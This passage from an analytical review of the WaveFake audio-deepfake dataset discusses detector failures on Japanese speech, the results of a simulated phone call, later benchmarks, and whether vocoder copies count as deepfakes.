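A network that had learned nothing useful would have an EER of about 0.5. To get close to 1, it has to separate real clips from fakes almost perfectly but rank the fakes as more real. For example, three real clips might score 1, 2 and 3 and three fakes 7, 8 and 9, on a scale where higher is meant to indicate real speech. A threshold of 5 would flag every real clip and pass every fake, so the EER would be 1. Someone who knew the order was reversed could flip the scores and have a perfect detector.

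RawNet2 therefore detected a difference between the JSUT recordings and their copies, but the difference led it to the wrong answer. This suggests that it had learned some property that distinguishes real from fake audio in LJSpeech but runs the opposite way in JSUT.

Background noise is one possible cause of the failures. If the copies of LJSpeech lose some of the laptop microphone's hiss, a network can learn to treat hiss as a sign of real speech. The JSUT recordings probably have much less background noise, so if a vocoder adds a little noise to them, the copies would look more real to the network than the originals. Frank and Schönherr did not test this. They attribute the failures more generally to overfitting, meaning the network learned peculiarities of its training data.

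The direction of the error also seems nearly arbitrary. Leaving out MelGAN gave RawNet2 a perfect result on JSUT, and leaving out the closely related MelGAN Large gave it an almost perfectly reversed one. Either set of English training clips could apparently have led to either result. Frank and Schönherr trained only one RawNet2 per training set, so the difference may come from the random starting point rather than the missing vocoder.

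The English results do not show which models will fail on Japanese speech. The two RawNet2 models with the lowest average error on the seven sets of LJSpeech copies, about 0.016 when trained without WaveGlow and 0.027 when trained without MelGAN Large, are both among the three that failed on JSUT. The model trained without HiFi-GAN had a higher English average, about 0.061, but was nearly perfect on the Japanese speaker. A developer who had only LJSpeech to test on would have chosen a model that failed on JSUT.

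### The simulated phone call

The paper opens with a fraud committed over the phone, so for their last experiment Frank and Schönherr simulated phone recordings of the text-to-speech phrases and both JSUT sets. They reused the detectors trained on six vocoders.

The GMMs became almost perfect. Their highest EER is 0.003 in the text, but the table has one result of 0.006. Their average EER on the two Japanese sets fell from about 0.070 with clean audio to 0.002. RawNet2 got worse, with its average EER rising from 0.035 to 0.280 on the text-to-speech phrases and from 0.406 to 0.522 on JSUT. The RawNet2 averages are approximate because the columns for Multi-band MelGAN and Parallel WaveGAN are identical in all three rows, which looks like a copying error.

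The GMM's improvement is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that GMM detectors need high frequencies, because a traditional phone line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz and would remove most of them. It also goes against later results. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, report that compression and transmission often make detectors generalise poorly.

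Frank and Schönherr do not describe the phone simulation or give its frequency range, codec or noise level. The usage instructions on the *WaveFake* code page cover training, evaluation and attribution but list no option for phone audio. Low frequencies may have been sufficient for detection, and the filter may have removed distracting differences between the recordings.

Another possibility is that only the fakes went through the phone filter. Frank and Schönherr report emulating a phone recording for the three test sets, which consist entirely of fakes, but do not mention the real clips used for comparison. If those clips kept their full frequency range, a GMM could have reached an EER near zero by telling phone audio from clean audio. The test is weak evidence about real calls until someone repeats it with a documented filter on both real and fake clips.

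RawNet2's decline may be due to a reliance on phase. In *Phase perturbation improves channel robustness for speech spoofing countermeasures*, Zang, Zhang and Duan hypothesise that detectors working on the waveform rely on phase, which many phone codecs alter heavily because they encode only magnitudes. LFCC features contain no phase, so the GMM would not suffer in this way. This explanation could apply to WaveFake only if the simulation included such a codec.

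### Whether the neural network did better

The abstract of the paper's version with ten sample sets states that neural networks "performed better on average" and that traditional models were more robust. This claim also appears on the code page, but not in the abstract in the conference proceedings.

With one training vocoder it is wrong, since the GMM with LFCC has less than half the average error of RawNet2. Frank and Schönherr acknowledge as much when they discuss that test. The claim has to rest on the leave-one-out results, and there it depends on which test sets go into the average. Averaging over all seven models of each kind gives these figures:

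| Test sets included | GMM with LFCC | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven sets of LJSpeech copies | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| The same seven and the text-to-speech phrases | 0.058 | 0.045 |
| Two JSUT sets | 0.070 | 0.406 |
| The nine sets in the printed averages | 0.067 | 0.126 |
| All ten sets | 0.060 | 0.117 |

RawNet2 does better than the GMM on the familiar English speaker, but its average error across all the sets is almost twice the GMM's, entirely because of JSUT. The best RawNet2 model has a lower error than the best GMM, 0.040 against 0.058, but only two of the seven RawNet2 models beat that GMM, and picking the best one requires knowing the JSUT results beforehand.

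The other half of the claim, that the GMM is more robust, fits the JSUT results better but does not hold for all data. Kawa and colleagues trained both detectors on a mixture of WaveFake, ASVspoof 2019 and the audio from FakeAVCeleb, a collection of fake videos, and tested them mostly on synthesis methods kept out of training. RawNet2 did better, with an EER of 0.14 to 0.24 over three ways of dividing the data, compared with 0.25 to 0.34 for the GMM. The real speech for training and testing came from the same corpora, which included many speakers, so none of the test data was as unfamiliar as JSUT was to a detector trained on LJSpeech. RawNet2's reversals may therefore be due more to training on a single voice and microphone than to the network's design.

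## How later researchers use WaveFake, and whether its clips are deepfakes

Researchers first used WaveFake mainly to train and compare detectors. SpecRNet, a network designed to run on modest hardware, was trained and tested in 2022 on WaveFake's clips and real LJSpeech recordings. The Attack Agnostic Dataset, from the same year, combined WaveFake with two other collections. More recent papers mostly use WaveFake to test detectors trained on other speech.

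### Scores on WaveFake

One of these papers, *MLAAD* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2024), presents a growing collection of text-to-speech output. Version 11 of the collection, from September 2026, has 1,153.6 hours of speech from 205 models in 54 languages, but the paper's experiments use version 1, which had 63 hours from 21 models. Müller and colleagues trained three detectors on each of four datasets, repeated every experiment five times, and measured how many WaveFake clips the detectors flagged. The detectors were RawGAT-ST, which works on the raw waveform, SSL W2V2, which builds on the pretrained speech network wav2vec 2.0, and WhisperDF, which builds on the speech recogniser Whisper. One of the training sets, In-the-Wild, consists of real and fake recordings collected online.

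*FlowFake* (Dhondiyal, Sharma and Vishwakarma, 2026) used WaveFake in the same way. Its detector has only about 34,000 parameters, and the detector's internal state follows a differential equation meant to capture how speech changes over time. The paper calls its main training set MLAAD version 1 but describes 54 synthesis systems in 23 languages, which matches version 3.

The table gives the percentage of WaveFake clips that each detector flagged as fake, with the standard deviation across runs.

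| Detector | Trained on ASVspoof 2019 | Trained on Fake or Real | Trained on In-the-Wild | Trained on MLAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | 15.0 ± 16.0 | 20.0 ± 44.7 | 65.3 ± 30.3 | 68.4 ± 41.7 |
| SSL W2V2 | 51.3 ± 28.5 | 1.5 ± 2.0 | 70.4 ± 35.4 | 69.8 ± 38.4 |
| WhisperDF | 2.2 ± 3.5 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 26.3 ± 40.0 | 97.2 ± 3.3 |
| FlowFake | not reported | 20.1 ± 1.2 | not reported | 90.4 ± 0.8 |

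Other researchers add real recordings and report an EER. In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) used ASVspoof 2019 to train a small classifier on the output of each of the 24 layers of XLS-R, a speech network. They ranked the layers by how well these classifiers did on six test sets, then trained their detector on the four best layers, leaving XLS-R unchanged. The detector had an EER of 3.76 percent on WaveFake and 11.03 percent on the newer ASVspoof 5.

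WaveFake was one of the six sets used to rank the layers, so it was not entirely new to the finished system. The effect is probably small. When Beheshti and colleagues repeated the ranking, leaving out each test set in turn, two of the four layers always stayed in the top four, and swapping one of the less stable layers for its usual substitute barely changed the average error. They used 13,100 real clips, the same number as in LJSpeech, so the Japanese fakes were apparently not compared with any real Japanese speech.

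### Why a fake-only test can flatter a detector

On a test set with no real speech, accuracy is the share of clips that the detector flags as fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would score 100 percent. Müller and colleagues chose accuracy partly because an EER cannot be calculated without real clips, but the choice makes their WaveFake results hard to interpret.

RawGAT-ST trained on Fake or Real averaged 20.0 percent on WaveFake with a standard deviation of 44.7, as would happen if one of the five runs flagged every clip and the other four flagged none. On In-the-Wild, which includes real speech, the same set-up averaged 49.8 percent, about chance. The standard deviation there was only 0.4, so the run that apparently did perfectly on WaveFake had probably learned very little.

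The best score in the table, WhisperDF's 97.2 percent, has a similar problem. The same detector scored 50.5 percent on Fake or Real and 54.3 percent on In-the-Wild. If those test sets had equal numbers of real and fake clips, as the training batches did, a detector that labels almost everything fake would produce this pattern. Müller and colleagues suggest that the strong WaveFake results, on English and Japanese clips, reflect the variety of languages in MLAAD, but a general bias towards "fake" would explain them equally well.

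FlowFake's 90.4 percent is more consistent across runs, but that doesn't rule out the same bias. Trained on MLAAD, it scored 52.7 percent on Fake or Real. It scored 80.0 percent on ASVspoof 2019, with an EER of 37.4 percent. By Beheshti and colleagues' count, about 90 percent of the clips in that evaluation set are fake, so labeling every clip fake would have scored higher. Dhondiyal and colleagues name LJSpeech as a real-only test set, which would have been a good check, but they report no score for it. Flagging 90 percent of WaveFake would be evidence that a detector can tell fake speech from real if it flagged only 10 percent of LJSpeech, but not if it flagged 90 percent of both.

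### Whether success on vocoder copies carries over

Frank and Schönherr tested mostly on copies of recordings because they expected a detector that succeeds on WaveFake's copies to succeed on ordinary synthetic speech too. Speech synthesisers end in a vocoder, so a detector that recognises vocoder output could catch fakes from many systems. Vocoders leave similar traces, so training a detector on some vocoders should help it recognise others. Copies of a vocoder's own training recordings should also be the best fakes it can make, and therefore the hardest to detect.

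Some newer synthesisers do not end in a separate vocoder. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives. End-to-end models such as VITS turn text into a waveform with a single network. Codec language models predict a sequence of audio tokens, which the decoder of a neural audio codec (a network for compressing sound) turns into speech. Both kinds of system still have to upsample, so they may leave marks similar to a vocoder's.

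The evidence that different vocoders leave shared traces is mixed. Mao and colleagues copied recordings of 39 English speakers with nine vocoders and tested eight detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. They report that MelGAN, HiFi-GAN and Parallel WaveGAN, all of which are in WaveFake, are easy to identify, with an EER as low as 0.57 percent. But this holds only for the best detector, and RawNet2 had an EER of 46.07 percent on the HiFi-GAN copies. What the detectors had learned about older vocoders helped much less with newer ones, for which the lowest EER was 14.37 percent for SiFi-GAN, 17.49 percent for Vocos and 25.92 percent for BigVGAN.

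*SpeechFake* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives better support for the claim that copies are the hardest case. Its dataset contains more than three million fakes made with 40 tools. Huang and colleagues trained separate detectors on text-to-speech, voice conversion and vocoder copies, then tested each on all three. They used AASIST, which learns from raw audio, and W2V+AASIST, which puts a pretrained XLS-R model in front of AASIST. The last column covers commercial text-to-speech services that none of the detectors had trained on.

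| Detector and training data | EER on text-to-speech (%) | EER on voice conversion (%) | EER on vocoder copies (%) | EER on commercial services (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, text-to-speech | 0.44 | 16.85 | 25.66 | 0.53 |
| AASIST, voice conversion | 18.71 | 2.18 | 35.31 | 14.34 |
| AASIST, vocoder copies | 23.44 | 41.63 | 9.53 | 26.87 |
| W2V+AASIST, text-to-speech | 1.01 | 9.78 | 14.34 | 0.20 |
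| W2V+AASIST, voice conversion | 5.81 | 3.82 | 18.26 | 9.35 |
| W2V+AASIST, vocoder copies | 9.34 | 17.38 | 7.77 | 23.79 |

Vocoder copies were hard to detect, as Frank and Schönherr expected. Detectors trained on text-to-speech or voice conversion did worst on them, and even detectors trained on vocoder copies made many errors on other copies. Training on copies also prepared detectors poorly for other kinds of fake speech. On the commercial services, W2V+AASIST had an EER of 23.79 percent after training on copies and 0.20 percent after training on text-to-speech.

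Huang and colleagues suggest that the vocoder set uses older methods that produce lower-quality audio, while the text-to-speech set is more varied and modern. Another likely reason is that vocoded copies lack a synthesiser's errors in rhythm and pronunciation.

A good score on WaveFake also does not reliably predict good performance on newer fakes. The detector W2V+AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.48 percent on WaveFake but 23.78 percent on SpeechFake's main test set. It did well on ASVspoof 5, another newer dataset, with an EER of 1.41 percent.

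Mao and colleagues also tested detectors on three text-to-speech systems that use HiFi-GAN as their vocoder. The lowest EER was 2.31 percent for Grad-TTS and 2.58 percent for FastSpeech 2, but 24.29 percent for Matcha-TTS. Matcha-TTS predicts its spectrograms by flow matching, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step. One detector, XLSR-Conformer, had an EER of 11.41 percent on HiFi-GAN copies of recordings but 49.85 percent on Matcha-TTS, which is no better than guessing. A detector that recognises a vocoder's copies of recordings may therefore miss the same vocoder's output when the spectrogram is generated from text.

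The Matcha-TTS clips may well contain the HiFi-GAN trace. Zhang and colleagues' classifier could identify vocoders in text-to-speech output, but they had trained it to do so. Mao and colleagues' detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, and none were trained on WaveFake. A detector trained on WaveFake's HiFi-GAN clips might do better on Matcha-TTS, but the benchmark does not test this.

### Whether a vocoder copy is a deepfake

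Researchers usually label every WaveFake clip as fake. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that tests a detector on 31 datasets, instead labels the clips "Vocoded Real" and counts a detector as correct when it accepts them as real. Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues argue that a vocoder alone changes neither the words nor how the speaker says them, so its output does not meet the definition of a deepfake.

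Under this rule, a detector combining XLS-R and AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019, was 2 percent accurate on WaveFake. With the usual labels, the same answers would be about 98 percent correct if Zhu and colleagues scored only the fakes. Their paper describes WaveFake as containing both real speech and copies, but the download has no real speech. Neither the paper nor the toolkit's code page, MuSAELab's *AUDDT* (2025), specifies which clips the figure covers.

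If they scored all 117,985 fakes together with the 13,100 real LJSpeech clips, an accuracy of 2 percent would mean that the detector accepted only about 2,600 clips as real, and so flagged at least 80 percent of the real ones. Its accuracy under the usual labels would then be between 88 and 92 percent. They seem less likely to have included the real clips, because Huang and colleagues' detector of the same design, also trained on ASVspoof 2019, separated WaveFake from real speech with an EER of 3.48 percent. The toolkit's table lists WaveFake as English only, so the Japanese copies may be missing.

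The share of WaveFake that a detector flags depends heavily on its training and threshold, whether or not flagging those clips is correct. Müller and colleagues' SSL W2V2, which has essentially the same design, flagged 51.3 percent of WaveFake on average after training on ASVspoof 2019.

Zhu and colleagues have a practical reason for their label. Video-call software often cleans up speech with a neural network, so a detector that flags any trace of neural processing will misclassify real speech as fake. When the researchers ran real recordings through five speech enhancement systems, a detector flagged 82 percent of the results as fake. They conclude that detectors probably use vocoder and codec traces as a shortcut.

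The shortcut is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The detector was only 8.7 percent accurate on real speech that had been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. These recordings involved no vocoder, so the detector evidently also misclassifies other kinds of unfamiliar sound as fake.

The opposing argument is that vocoder traces are useful evidence because so many forgeries contain them. Huang and colleagues count vocoder copies as one of three types of fake speech, alongside text-to-speech and voice conversion. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge earlier reports that training on such copies improves detection, but expect it to cause more false alarms too. Adding enhanced speech to the training data as real examples would not easily solve this, since some enhancement systems use vocoders or codecs themselves, so similar traces would appear under both labels.

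Which label is better depends on what the detector is for. A journalist checking whether a politician said a sentence needs a detector that accepts a cleaned-up recording of the politician saying it as genuine. For that purpose, Zhu and colleagues' label is better, and a high score on WaveFake could even be a warning sign. A researcher studying vocoder traces needs to know which clips went through a vocoder, which the original label records. AUDDT supports both uses because its users can change the labels.

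"Vocoded Real" does not fit the 16,285 text-to-speech clips, however, in which a synthetic version of the LJSpeech reader's voice speaks sentences the reader never recorded. These are deepfakes even by Zhu and colleagues' definition, and a detector that flags them should get credit.

### Two speakers and a widely shared source

In their June 2026 audit of 39 datasets, Staněk and colleagues list two speakers for WaveFake, both women, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a detector treats men and women equally. This limitation is common, since only 19 of the 39 datasets report speaker counts and labels for both sexes.

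The audit also traces where each dataset's real speech came from. LJSpeech is among the most reused sources, along with the English corpus VCTK and the Mandarin corpus AISHELL. LJSpeech comes from LibriVox, a library of volunteer audiobook recordings that also supplied LibriSpeech and LibriTTS. Researchers often train a detector on one dataset and test it on another to show that it works on new material. If both datasets draw on LJSpeech, the detector may simply recognise the reader or the microphone. Staněk and colleagues warn that this can inflate results. They could not measure the overlap precisely because the documentation for many datasets doesn't list the recordings or speakers used.

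This may affect the MLAAD results on WaveFake. MLAAD takes its real speech from another corpus, M-AILABS, but some of its text-to-speech models were trained on single-speaker sets such as LJSpeech. If the version used to train the detectors included models trained on LJSpeech, that reader's voice appeared only in the fake training clips. The detectors could then have flagged WaveFake clips because of her voice, in which case they would have flagged her real recordings too. Beheshti and colleagues' score is less likely to have this problem, because ASVspoof 2019 draws on VCTK and their test included real clips.

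Huang and colleagues found that detection accuracy depended little on the speaker. They trained the detector AASIST on 100 real speakers and 10 synthetic voices from the text-to-speech system TorToiSe. The EER was 0.06 percent when the test used the same speakers and 0.43 percent when all the speakers, real and synthetic, were new. The highest EER, 0.64 percent, came from pairing familiar real speakers with new synthetic voices. Huang and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned signs of synthesis and did not depend on memorised voices.

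That result is reassuring for varied training sets but is weak evidence about WaveFake. Training on 100 real speakers should help a detector learn to ignore who is talking, but LJSpeech contains only one speaker. The test also kept the same generator and language throughout. When RawNet2 failed on WaveFake's Japanese clips, the speaker, the language and the room had all changed at once.

Language may have contributed to that failure. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, AASIST trained on English and Chinese had an EER of 0.60 percent on English and 8.95 percent on Japanese, even though it had trained on clips from the same generators. W2V+AASIST, whose XLS-R component had already been trained on speech in many languages, had an EER of 0.22 percent on Japanese.
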